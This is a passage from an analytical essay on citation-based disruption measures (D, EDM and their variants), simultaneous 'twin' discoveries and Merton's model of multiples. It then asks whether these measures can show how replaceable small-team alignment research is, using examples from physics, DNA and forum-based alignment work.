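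From these walks, the program learns a past vector and a future vector for every paper, each a list of numbers that acts as a position on a map. When a walk moves forward in time, the program adjusts the paper's future vector to better predict the past vectors of the papers that build on it. When a walk moves backward, the program adjusts the paper's past vector to better predict the future vectors of its sources.

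After training, a paper's future vector points roughly in the average direction of its descendants' past vectors. If the descendants draw on the same earlier work as the paper itself, its two vectors lie close together. If they have moved on to something else, the vectors diverge. The score is

EDM = 1 − cos(f, p),

where f is the future vector, p is the past vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical directions give 0, a right angle gives 1, and opposite directions give 2.

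Walks pass through many papers, so one link between twins has little influence on either vector, though it probably has some. If B cites A, training moves B's past vector towards A's future vector, which resembles B's own future vector because the twins have the same readers. That would lower B's EDM slightly, or more if B has few references. The effect can't have been large in the J/ψ case, since Rock-Torcivia reports that both papers were in the top 5–7% by EDM.

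### Results on prize-winning and milestone papers

Kim and colleagues calculated the EDM for 54.9 million papers in Web of Science, 644,000 papers from the American Physical Society (APS) and 7.4 million patents. They then checked whether it picked out 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers and 278 papers that APS editors had chosen as milestones. (The Brighter Side's *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs* gives these two counts.)

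Each 10-percentile rise in EDM multiplied a paper's odds of being a Nobel paper by 1.34 and its odds of being a milestone by 1.23. A paper at the 90th percentile therefore had about 3.2 times the median paper's odds of being a Nobel paper and 2.3 times its odds of being a milestone. D had no statistically significant association with either set.

D seems to have failed this test because it places landmark papers at both extremes. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in their own set of Nobel papers, which were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to have the most disruptive scores and three to six times as likely to have the most developmental ones. They interpret the developmental papers as major discoveries that extended earlier work. Kim and colleagues suggest that many low scores come from twin discoveries.

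Kim and colleagues examined the 57 milestone papers in the bottom 10% for D. Twenty-five of them had low scores because of citations between simultaneous discoverers or between papers in a series by one team. They say that the cluster of low scores largely disappears without these papers. Removing the 25 lowers the share of milestones in the bottom 10% from 21% (57 of 278), about twice what one would expect by chance, to 13% (32 of 253).

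But they describe this inspection only for low-scoring papers, and removing papers from the bottom of a list is bound to make the rest look better. The remaining 32 may include many truly developmental papers, so both interpretations could be partly right.

Kim and colleagues list eleven papers on which D and the EDM disagree most. These are eight of them, with 100 as the most disruptive percentile.

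| Paper | Subject | Listed partner | D percentile | EDM percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (1964) | Higgs mechanism | Englert and Brout (1964) | 0.1 | 95.9 |
| Gross and Wilczek (1973) | Strong nuclear force | Politzer (1973) | 0.4 | 94.6 |
| Politzer (1973) | Strong nuclear force | Gross and Wilczek (1973) | 0.2 | 94.2 |
| Baltimore (1970) | Copying RNA into DNA | Temin and Mizutani (1970) | 0.0 | 94.7 |
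| Temin and Mizutani (1970) | Copying RNA into DNA | Baltimore (1970) | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Kohn and Sham (1965) | Electrons in materials | Hohenberg and Kohn (1964) | 0.1 | 95.9 |
| Weinberg (1967) | Electroweak theory | Glashow (1961) | 1.3 | 95.6 |
| Bloom and colleagues (1969) | Structure of the proton | Breidenbach and colleagues (1969) | 1.3 | 95.1 |

In their summary, Kim and colleagues describe the discoveries in their list as simultaneous ones by independent teams, but not all of them were. The first five papers fit that description. However, Walter Kohn was an author of both papers on electrons in materials, Glashow's paper came out six years before Weinberg's, and one collaboration wrote both papers on the proton. Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* more carefully says that the largest disagreements involve either independent discoveries or work spread over several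 publications.

When the same people split one discovery into two papers, D falls just as it does with twins, but the split doesn't show that anyone else would have made the discovery. Splitting could also distort comparisons of team size. If large collaborations more often split a discovery into several papers that cite each other, their scores will be lower for a reason unrelated to how disruptive the discovery was.

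### Searching for twins in physics

If two papers report the same breakthrough, later researchers should use them in similar ways, so their future vectors should be nearly the same. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for unknown twins by searching for papers published in the same year whose future vectors were nearest neighbours. They found 18,417 candidate pairs.

They checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and judged 64 (80%) to be simultaneous discoveries. According to The Brighter Side, only 34 of the 64 were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had split related findings across publications. For studying replaceability, the success rate is therefore 34 in 80, or about 43%. Discarding pairs that share an author would be an easy improvement, though it would not catch collaborations that divide their members among papers.

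The source of the 18,417 pairs is not entirely clear. The Brighter Side reports that they were in the APS data, while Kim and colleagues' summary gives the source as Web of Science. The difference matters because Web of Science has about 85 times as many papers. If no paper belongs to two pairs, they would cover 5.7% of the APS papers or less than 0.1% of those in Web of Science.

The APS figure seems more likely, since Rock-Torcivia also says that the 80 candidates came from that dataset. If 43% of all APS pairs were independent, about 2.4% of APS papers would have a twin, close to the 2–3% rates from other fields. I would not put much weight on this agreement, because highly cited pairs are probably easier to get right than obscure ones.

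 The search also misses twins from different calendar years, papers with few citations, and discoveries in communities that never cite each other.

### Variants that soften the penalty

The one-reference index (1D) reduces the problem by averaging a paper's scores against each of its references. Suppose B has 30 references, one of which is its twin A, and nobody else cites the other 29. B scores −1 against A and 1 against each of the others, so its 1D is (29 − 1)/30, or 0.93, while its D is −1.

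In a more realistic case, 100 other papers cite each of the 29 references without citing B. Citing A then lowers B's 1D from 0.50 to 0.45. If a different 100 papers cite each reference, D falls from about 0.03 to −0.03, which is a smaller change but reverses the sign.

Huang and Xie's citation-weighted version of 1D gives much less protection. In the first case, A has 101 citations (100 from later papers and one from B) and each of the other references has one, so the weighted score is (29 − 101)/130, or −0.55. Equal weights work better here only because they give every reference little weight, including a predecessor that B actually extended.

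Another variant requires five shared references, a threshold that a single twin can't meet. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) call it DI5 in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*. In the original example, though, DI5 removes all 100 later papers and leaves no score. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes a third approach, which drops a paper's most highly cited references. This would often remove a famous twin, but also the famous predecessor whose displacement D is supposed to measure.

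In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight indices, including D, DI5 and 1D, on five sets of prize-winning and other honoured papers. DI5 and 1D ranked these papers above others much more reliably than D did. But citation counts did better than any of the eight, and adding 1D to them improved the ranking in only one set, by less than half a percentage point. There was little room for improvement, since citation counts alone identified Nobel papers almost perfectly, but the result strengthens the suspicion that 1D does well on such tests because it partly measures citations.

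Zhou and colleagues did not test the EDM, which may have the same weakness. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang (2026) applied the EDM to submissions to a machine-learning conference. The EDM ranked a paper from the most-cited 2% above another paper 83% of the time, compared with 60% for D.

### A correlation built into the index

Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers have a twin, and 20% of papers are truly disruptive whether or not they have one. If half of the disruptive papers with twins lose their high scores by citing the twin, 1,950 papers will still score as disruptive, and 50 of those will have a twin. So 2.6% of the papers that score as disruptive will have a twin, compared with 5.6% of the rest. Disruptive work would seem to be duplicated less than half as often as other work, although the true rate is 5% for both.

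A raw correlation between high D and the absence of twins would therefore prove little. The bias could be especially strong in Bikard's list of twin papers, because his program finds pairs that later papers cite together, and these joint citations lower the score.

A low D is just as ambiguous. The paper may have extended earlier work, or it may report a breakthrough that two teams made at once. Someone who used D to find replaceable research might be right that the second kind of paper was replaceable, but for the wrong reason, since its score would be low only because a duplicate existed.

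Switching to the EDM could introduce the opposite bias. Discoveries with duplicates tend to have more citations, so if the EDM gives higher scores to highly cited papers, it could make disruptive work look easier to duplicate than it is.

Kim and colleagues show that D mismeasures the disruptiveness of many twins and that citation patterns can help find them. They did not compare how often more and less disruptive papers have twins, so their study leaves open whether a disruptive discovery is less likely to have one.

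A fair comparison would require removing each known twin from the other's reference list before calculating D. The scores still would not be fully comparable, because twins also split citations. If a lone discovery had 200 citations and 200 other papers cited only its sources, its D would be 200/400, or 0.5. If two teams made the discovery and each paper got half the citations, each would score 100/300, or 0.33, even if neither cited the other. Researchers would also need to identify twins without using citations, as Hill and Stein did with the upload dates of protein structures.

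## Whether disruptive breakthroughs arrive singly or in multiples

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study on small teams, later co-wrote *Is Science Inevitable?* with Li and colleagues. They identify breakthroughs with the disruption index (D) and conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, so science would have advanced without any particular discoverer. If they are right, small teams may produce more disruptive work, but somebody else would have produced most of it anyway, which makes it harder to use the 2019 study to find hard-to-replace research.

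### Grouping papers by what they displace

Earlier researchers found multiples by reading history. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 in detail, and Dean Simonton's list of 1,434, the longest so far, took ten years of manual searching. This method is harder to use for recent work because duplicates now attract less attention. Of Merton's multiples from before 1700, 92% led to a priority dispute, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century.

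Li and colleagues wanted a method that would work on millions of papers. If D measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, two papers that displace the same reference should be alternative answers to the same question, and therefore "functionally equivalent". From more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020, they kept the 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, then grouped those that shared a most-cited reference.

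A language model apparently did the final sorting. According to the caption of their main figure, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, identified 624 multiples, but the paper doesn't explain how. The supplement describes only a different task, in which the researchers gave a smaller model the titles and abstracts of a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference, and asked whether the disruptive paper's innovation was in theory or in method. That task doesn't compare two papers that displaced the same reference, so it can't show that they made the same discovery.

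At least one of the smaller model's answers was also doubtful. It gave Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks a 63% probability of being theory, though Li and colleagues themselves use that paper as their example of an innovation in method.

The figure of 624 fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, which says that breakthroughs are "multiple, not singular". If it counts groups of two or three papers, those groups contain between 1,248 and 1,872 papers, or 10–15% of the sample. For half of the sample to belong to a multiple, the average group would need about ten papers. (The model may have screened only part of the sample, in which case the true share could be higher.)

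### Merton's model and the long tail

Li and colleagues test their groups against a model they attribute to Merton. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of μ discoverers, the probability of exactly k is

μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!.

If μ is 1, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person makes it 37% of the time, and two people make it 18% of the time. Six or more people should make it only 0.06% of the time.

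The real distributions have a much longer tail than the Poisson model predicts, so large groups are more common. Li and colleagues found this in their own data, in Merton's and Simonton's lists, and in 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that Merton had the wrong mathematics but was right that discoveries are inevitable.

The long tail doesn't support that conclusion. A long tail can arise simply because discoveries differ in how many people are close to making them. Suppose half of all discoveries have an average of 0.2 discoverers and half have 1.8, so the overall average is still 1. The share with six or more discoverers rises from 0.06% to 0.5%, but the share that nobody makes also rises, from 37% to 49%. In general, for a given average, more variation between discoveries means more discoveries with many discoverers and more that nobody makes.

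Another possible cause is that the discoverers influenced one another. The caption of the same figure describes multiple discoveries as "not independent". If one group's success draws in others, the later papers are not evidence that anyone would have made the discovery without the first group.

The tail in the new data could also come from the grouping itself. A few references are cited enormously often, so grouping almost any collection of papers by each paper's most-cited reference will produce a few very large groups. Merton's and Simonton's lists don't have this problem, but they contain only multiples, so they can't show what share of discoveries are singletons. Researchers were already arguing about the right distribution in 1986, when Simonton analysed a competing model by Brannigan and Wanner in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*.

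Merton also had an argument that did not depend on counting multiples. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises it, scientists worry so much about priority because singletons would have been multiples if one scientist had not forestalled the others. But Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists showed that scientists are poor judges of how close their rivals are.

Merton thought discoveries were inevitable in the sense that other scientists would eventually rediscover everything a genius had found. But he thought it would take a group of them to do it, so a scientist can be hard to replace even if each of their discoveries is fairly easy to replace.

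### Displacing the same reference

Li and colleagues compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles. Gas lamps also replaced candles, and although they weren't an independent invention of the light bulb, they are a decent substitute for someone who wants to read at night. This is the best argument for their approach, because replaceability depends on whether someone else would have met the same need, even with a different invention.

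A paper's most-cited reference is often a poor guide to what need the paper met. The most-cited reference in John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. That book also contains a theory of rational choice under risk, so a paper that displaced this theory would fall in the same group as Nash's. The most-cited reference in Mayor and Queloz's 1995 paper on the discovery of a planet orbiting a sun-like star is a survey of double stars that Mayor had co-written, but finding the planet did not give a better answer to the survey's question.

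Li and colleagues also rely on the finding that disruptive papers often share a field with their most-cited reference. Here, 62% of the top 2% of papers by D do. But their classification divides science into only 292 fields, so two papers can share one without addressing the same problem. Equivalence also requires both papers in a pair to share the reference's field. If each paper independently has a 62% chance of doing so, both will in only 38% of pairs.

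The papers in a group may also be far apart in time, since Li and colleagues mention no limit on the gap. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examines how far disruptive papers are from their most-cited references in topic and time, but judging duplication requires the distance between two papers that displaced the same reference. If they appeared 15 years apart, the later team had plenty of time to read the earlier paper.

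The method can also miss real twins, because citing a twin lowers D. In data from Kim and colleagues, Higgs's paper has a negative D because it cites Englert and Brout. Without that citation, its D would be 0.28, high enough to enter the sample. Englert and Brout's paper also falls below the cutoff. Both J/ψ papers have negative scores, though one would score 0.80 without the citations between them. The method would therefore probably miss two of the best-known multiples in modern physics. Since grouping unrelated papers inflates the count and missing twins reduces it, the true number could be higher or lower than 624.

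Even a perfect count of duplicates would not show whether disruptive work is duplicated less often than other work, because the sample contains only disruptive papers. Suppose 12% of them had a duplicate. The second step in the argument from small teams would hold if the share among equally cited but less disruptive papers was 20%, and fail if it was 5%.

### Church and Turing, Franklin and Gosling

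Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are the stronger of the paper's two historical examples. Both worked on whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable, a problem David Hilbert had made famous. In 1936 Church published a proof that none could, using the lambda calculus, a formal system for describing functions. Turing reached the same answer by imagining a simple machine, and learned of Church's result only after drafting his own paper. That same year Emil Post described something very like Turing's machine without seeing Turing's work.

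So other people would have produced the theorem almost immediately and something like the machine fairly soon. Church's paper alone would not have fully replaced Turing's. Kurt Gödel doubted that Church had captured what a mechanical procedure is, and Turing's analysis convinced him.

It is less clear that Li and colleagues' method would have found this pair. Their text and supplementary table treat Church and Turing as siblings who both displaced a 1931 paper by Gödel, but in the figure caption and an example they gave the language model, Turing displaces Church. The method uses only each paper's most-cited reference, so the two are not siblings if Turing's most-cited reference is by Church. Turing's paper also has a D of 0.22 here, barely above the cutoff, although Lin, Li and Wu reported 0.71 elsewhere. They give no score for Church's paper.

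The other example is the structure of DNA. Li and colleagues write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953, the same year as Watson and Crick. Franklin had drafted a paper describing two helical chains before she saw Watson and Crick's model. But her draft did not include the pairing of bases between the chains, and that pairing suggested how DNA copies itself.

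Franklin also worked independently of Watson and Crick, but they relied on measurements from her laboratory. If they had not found the structure, Franklin or another competitor would probably have completed it soon. The delay could have been longer without Franklin, because Watson and Crick would have lost some of their most important evidence. Counting the two papers as one multiple therefore makes Franklin's contribution look more replaceable than it was.

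### Discoveries nobody else was close to

Someone who wants to do hard-to-replace research might prefer to study discoveries that no one else was close to making. In 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also wrote *Leading the parade*, noted that nobody seemed to have compiled a list of such discoveries, although Wikipedia has a list of multiple discoveries. In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, he asked readers for candidates and tentatively suggested four: Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Pasteur's work on germ theory.

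Special relativity is probably the weakest of these examples. Wentworth recalled that Poincaré and Lorentz had the mathematics 20 years earlier and that nobody had understood what it meant. But Lorentz published his equations in nearly final form only in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper. Einstein later called the theory "ripe for discovery in 1905".

Others had noticed the antibiotic effects of mould about 30 years before Alexander Fleming, but nobody had investigated it as a medicine. This is decent evidence that penicillin had a low rediscovery rate. However, Fleming's 1929 report didn't produce a usable drug either, and a team at Oxford had to take up the work a decade later. Without Fleming, the drug might therefore have been delayed by less than the 30-year gap suggests, if someone had come across the mould again in the 1930s.

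Wentworth's evidence on germ theory is that microscopes had been available for two centuries and that he knew of nobody else close to combining the observations, theory and applications as Pasteur did. Robert Koch, who showed in 1876 that a particular bacterium causes anthrax, seems like a plausible replacement within a couple of decades. The magazine Nautilus describes testing such claims by asking who would have made the discovery if the famous scientist had not, which at least gives historians a named candidate to check.

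One reply to Wentworth objected that singletons are very hard to verify. Shannon's and Einstein's fields accepted their ideas quickly, which may mean that the fields were ready for them and that close competitors simply never got the chance to publish. The reply suggested three kinds of evidence that might be convincing:

- Everyone in a small research community says that they were nowhere near the discovery. (They may just be gracious, and they can't know what their students would have done a year later.)
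- A result is lost, and experts recognise it as a major advance when it turns up decades later. The example is a proof found among a dead mathematician's papers.
- A donor puts a billion dollars into a neglected subject, and major advances follow. Money was then probably the bottleneck.

The best of these kinds of evidence is a lost result that is still new when someone finds it, because it shows what other people did without the discovery. Such cases are rare, and they are biased toward work that had no influence at the time.

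According to the same reply, even a duplicated discovery can have a large effect if progress is sequential. Suppose the world makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year, and each has to wait for the one before it. If one discovery comes a year early, so does every later one. The gain is $1 billion every year for as long as the sequence lasts, rather than just once. Few fields are this orderly, but in a field that resembles this model, being a year ahead of a rival is worth much more than the discovery's annual value times the delay.

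### Mendel's neglected laws

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until several researchers reported the same laws in 1900. The 34-year gap makes Mendel's work look very hard to replace, but he seems to have changed the course of biology very little because so few people used his laws during that time.

The earlier formula for a discoverer's impact, b × T (yearly value times years of delay), assumes that people start using the work immediately. If they take A years to do so, and the replacement would have caught on at once, the impact is

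b × (T − A), or zero if A is larger than T.

For Mendel, T and A are both about 34, so the result is roughly zero. (Historians disagree about how much the researchers of 1900 owed to reading Mendel. If his paper helped them interpret their own results, T was longer and his impact was greater.)

This matters for small teams because their papers tend to win recognition late. If later researchers learned something from one of Wu and colleagues' "sleeping beauties", its authors may have saved the field years of work. If those researchers made the discovery themselves and found the old paper afterwards, its authors mostly gained credit. The citation record can look the same in both cases, with few or no citations for decades and then a burst.

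Merton pointed out that a published discovery can get lost among everything else scientists publish, and that a second, independent report makes people more likely to notice and believe it. The second discoverer of a neglected result may therefore contribute more than the first.

### A direct test

A good test of the argument from small teams would measure duplication directly, and count duplicates in the same way for disruptive and ordinary papers and for small and large teams. It could work like this:

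1. Take a large random sample of papers from one field and search for independent duplicates of each. The search should use the papers' text and dates, and the people who confirm the matches should not know the disruption scores or team sizes.
2. Treat each pair of twins as a single paper when calculating D. A later paper that cites either twin counts as citing the discovery, and citations between the twins don't count at all.
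3. Match each highly disruptive paper with a less disruptive one from the same year, with a similar number of citations and a reference list of similar length.
4. Compare how often papers have a duplicate in four groups: disruptive and less disruptive papers by small teams, and the same by large teams.

Merging the twins removes the penalty for citing a twin and recombines the citations they had split. In the earlier example of twins that split 200 citations, merging them raises D from 0.33 to 0.5, the same as for a lone discovery. Each twin should keep its own team size, so that when a small team and a large team duplicate each other, the duplicate counts in both size groups.

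The argument from small teams implies that disruptive papers will have fewer duplicates than less disruptive ones, and that small teams' papers will have fewer than large teams'. If only the prediction about disruption holds, team size doesn't help predict how replaceable a paper is. If small teams' papers have fewer duplicates at every level of disruption, funders could use team size and ignore the disruption index.

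Comparing duplication rates would require a manageable number of papers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 papers in each group if the rates were 5% and 2.5%, and about 6,700 in each group if they were 5% and 4%.

Physics would be a sensible place to start, because Kim and colleagues have published their list of candidate twins. They drew the pairs from about 332,500 physics papers with at least five citations, and around 11% of those papers have a candidate twin. If candidates prove to be real twins as often as the hand-checked pairs did, nearly 5% of the papers have a real twin. That is about double the earlier estimate, which included papers with fewer citations.

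Kim and colleagues found the candidates from citation patterns, though, so the list could not replace a text-based search. They also counted a pair as independent only if the authors acknowledged the other discovery, for example by writing that they had recently become aware of similar work. This rule misses twins whose authors never heard of each other, and favours the pairs most likely to have lost their high D by citing each other.

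Researchers would also need to record when each discovery became public. A team that keeps a result private for 18 months gives rivals six times as long to duplicate it as a team that posts a preprint after three months. If small teams post their work sooner, their discoveries will have fewer duplicates even if just as many people are working on the same problems. The comparison should therefore use the number of duplicates per year that a result stays private.

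## Applying disruption and team-size measures to alignment research

Physics suits a direct test because databases record its papers and references fairly well. Alignment research is much harder to measure because much of its theory first appeared as forum posts, which citation databases generally leave out, and many of its papers have had only two or three years to attract citations. None of the bibliometric studies of AI safety discussed below reports disruption scores, and it's possible that nobody has published any for alignment papers. The closest is Fan Huang's 2026 analysis of submissions to a machine-learning conference, most of which are presumably not about alignment.

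### Where alignment research appears

The most useful census is already old. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and 707 papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for computing, mathematics and physics. They also collected blogs and reports. Theory was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A database that held all of those papers and none of the posts would cover a quarter of the two combined, and probably much less of the theory. (Posts vary enormously in length and ambition, so a quarter of the items may be more or less than a quarter of the research.)

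More recent studies count papers, and their totals depend heavily on their sources. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to filter these down to 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. They left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers almost the same years but counts only 693 papers on safety and reliability, 438 of them academic and 255 corporate, after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

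Nobody seems to have measured what share of alignment research is in the citation databases, but researchers keep having to supplement them. *Real-World Gaps* combines OpenAlex with data scraped from elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of safety papers with work from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors.

Sampling choices can also exclude conceptual work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: training on human feedback, safety evaluation, robustness, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). All four are mainly experimental. A disruption study that chose its papers this way could report a precise result for "alignment research" that reflected almost no conceptual work.

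### Team sizes

Roytburg and Miller's counts imply a minimum average team size for safety papers. They found 9,634 people who had written only safety papers, 1,233 of whom had written at least two. The 2,874 safety papers must therefore have at least 9,634 + 1,233 = 10,867 author credits, or 3.8 per paper. The true average is higher because this count leaves out people who wrote both safety and ethics papers.

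*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the average AI preprint on arXiv had about 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, and that industry papers had larger teams. So safety papers at conferences may well have teams of ordinary size for the field.

In the 2022 collection, most forum posts had one or a few authors, while some arXiv papers had very long author lists. But the forum did not initially let posts list several authors, so some of the older posts with one listed author were presumably joint work.

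This fits the belief that conceptual alignment work comes from very small teams, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of subject and venue. Theorists may appear to work alone partly because they post on a forum. It would be better to compare conceptual and experimental papers from the same conference, but no study seems to have done this.

Even if the difference is real, it predicts very little about disruption. Leibel and Bornmann estimate that disruption falls by about 0.009 standard deviations per additional author, so a solo paper should score only 0.025 standard deviations above one with 3.8 authors. Scoring this literature probably introduces far larger errors.

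### Why the scores would mislead

Missing references cause the most obvious error. A forum post usually links to its sources in the text instead of listing them at the end. If a database includes the post but not its links, the post gets the maximum score of 1, even if it mostly extends earlier posts. The usual remedy, dropping papers with fewer than ten references, would remove many posts.

A subtler error occurs when the database omits citations by forum readers. Suppose an idea develops over several posts before someone writes it up as a paper. Forum readers cite both the paper and the posts, while academics cite only the paper, perhaps because it looks more respectable in a reference list. If the database includes only the academics' citations, the paper appears to have displaced the posts it summarised.

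The citation window is also a problem. Scores may need ten years to settle, and few alignment papers are that old. Of the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected for 2021 to 2025, 61% appeared in 2024 and 2025. When a field grows this fast, citations from newcomers dominate the scores of older papers. If preprints from 2022 through 2025 were all equally likely to cite a given 2021 paper, 68% of its citations by the end of 2025 would come from the last two years. Newcomers may know an idea only through its most famous paper, and if they cite that paper without citing its sources, the paper's D rises.

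Finally, a paper in a new field can have a high D because few other papers cite its references. Suppose 30 later papers cite it alone and 10 cite it with at least one of its references. If only 20 other papers cite the references without citing the paper, D is 20/60, or 0.33. In an older field where 4,000 do, D is 20/4,040, or 0.005, even though the paper itself was cited in the same way. A high D in alignment may therefore mean only that the earlier literature was sparse. The bias can also go the other way, because conceptual papers sometimes cite classics of economics or philosophy that have thousands of citations, which would bring their scores close to zero.

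A sparse literature is some evidence that a contribution was hard to replace, since it suggests that few people were working on the subject. D might therefore predict replaceability in alignment even if displacement had nothing to do with it. But counting the earlier papers on the topic would be a simpler way to use this evidence, and the count doesn't depend on how later authors cite those papers.

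### One researcher and a thousand agents

Author counts are also becoming a worse guide to how much work went into a paper. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how a researcher and dozens of AI agents spent 11 days producing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, "a small team" started the run, and people occasionally commented on priorities. The only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

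In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent split up the work and assigned it to the other 999. (This was not an independent rediscovery, because the agents started with a sketch of the route and 47 results from the first proof.)

A citation database could record this team's size in several ways, none of which would include an agent. The technical note on the first run names the company as its only author. The article on the second run lists five people in its byline but only one in its metadata.

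The number of authors used to reflect both how many people had to agree on a direction and how much labour was available to pursue it. James Evans's explanation for why large teams are less disruptive, that they have to find common ground, concerns only the need for agreement. A researcher with a thousand AI agents might choose a problem as freely as someone working alone and then pursue it with the labour of a large laboratory. But if the agents favour familiar ideas, a solo paper could resemble the work of a large team, and the author list would be the same in either case.

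Agents already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix failures that people had already identified in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the released version. The experiment suggests that the work of fixing well-understood problems is becoming easy to replace, but it provides much less evidence about the work of identifying them.

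### The return of solo papers

After a long decline, solo papers are becoming more common. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that their share of arXiv submissions fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject areas, including computer science. Alsudais did not test whether AI was responsible.

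*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) reports that, across 26 fields, the decline in solo authorship stopped or reversed at around the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The change was generally larger in fields where AI can take over coauthors' writing, coding and statistics, and absent in physics and chemistry, which depend more on shared equipment. The evidence that AI caused the change is correlational, and the end of the pandemic may have contributed.

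The most important finding for the small-team argument is that people who published alone after 2022 stayed as close to their earlier collaborative work as people who kept their coauthors, and their papers covered a 23% narrower range of topics. They don't look like the solo authors in the 2019 study, who draw on old and unpopular sources. If all of the rise in the share of solo papers from 11.1% to 17.0% comes from papers that would previously have had coauthors, such papers now make up about a third of solo papers.

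AI's effect on team size seems small so far. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the wording of papers with at least two authors to estimate how much AI had modified the text. In PLoS journals, papers with strong signs of AI use averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for similar papers without them. The difference was almost the same in Nature journals but not statistically significant.

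A fall in solo papers in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because arXiv's submission rules now affect author counts. Since October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two new papers a month. Alsudais points out that a team can spread its submissions among its members, which a solo author can't do.

### More overlap without citations

Papers have also started to resemble each other more. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared papers from eight fields with a fixed-size sample of work from the previous five years, so that growth in the literature would not by itself create more matches. The share of text that closely resembled earlier work averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. In machine learning, the share roughly tripled.

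Only about 5% of the matching pairs had a citation between them. Uncited predecessors like these can make a paper look more disruptive than it is.

The growing overlap could also mean that rediscovery rates are rising. Doron-Arad and Mossel used a language model to classify the matches and found 139 pairs of passages in 2025 that expressed essentially the same scientific idea, compared with about 26 a year before 2021. Researchers who consult the same AI models might well arrive at the same ideas. But the study matched passages rather than whole contributions, and AI may instead be spreading standard ways of explaining things. A text-based search for duplicates would now need more careful checking by experts in the field.

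### Comparisons that could still work

A defensible study of team size and disruption would use alignment papers from the same conference and year, published before late 2022, with at least ten references that the database records properly. It should report the local displacement score d alongside D. However, most of the papers would be experimental, and the oldest, which have the most reliable scores, would date from when the field was tiny.

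For conceptual work, someone could build a citation network by hand from the links between forum posts and papers, since a few thousand posts is a manageable number. The network could help show which posts displaced earlier ones, but it would be a poor test of team size if nearly all the posts have one or two authors.

Searching directly for duplicates seems more promising, since forum posts carry exact dates. But authors can post their ideas almost immediately. If the rediscovery rate is 5% a year and an author keeps an idea private for two weeks, the chance that someone else reaches it in that time is about 1 in 500. Nearly every idea on the forum would then appear to have only one discoverer.

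Duplicates from communities that rarely read each other would be more informative, because each community has longer to reach an idea before hearing of it from the other. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network were within either the safety community or the ethics community. Coauthorship is an imperfect guide to what people read, but the two groups may be separate enough to serve as a natural experiment, like scientists on opposite sides of a war. A concept that both groups developed independently would probably have been easy to replace.

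## Whether small-team alignment concepts were found independently by others

Until someone compares communities in this way, the best evidence on duplicate discoveries in alignment comes from the histories of individual ideas. For each idea, it helps to know how many people wrote it up, who else reached it, how closely the versions matched, how many years apart they appeared, and whether other researchers could already see the problem.

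The ideas below are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Program equilibrium is an obvious choice because several people described it, and logical induction is one because alignment researchers sometimes cite it as an idea nobody else was close to finding. The share of these ideas that others found independently therefore can't be used to estimate the share across the field.

### Program equilibrium

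In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

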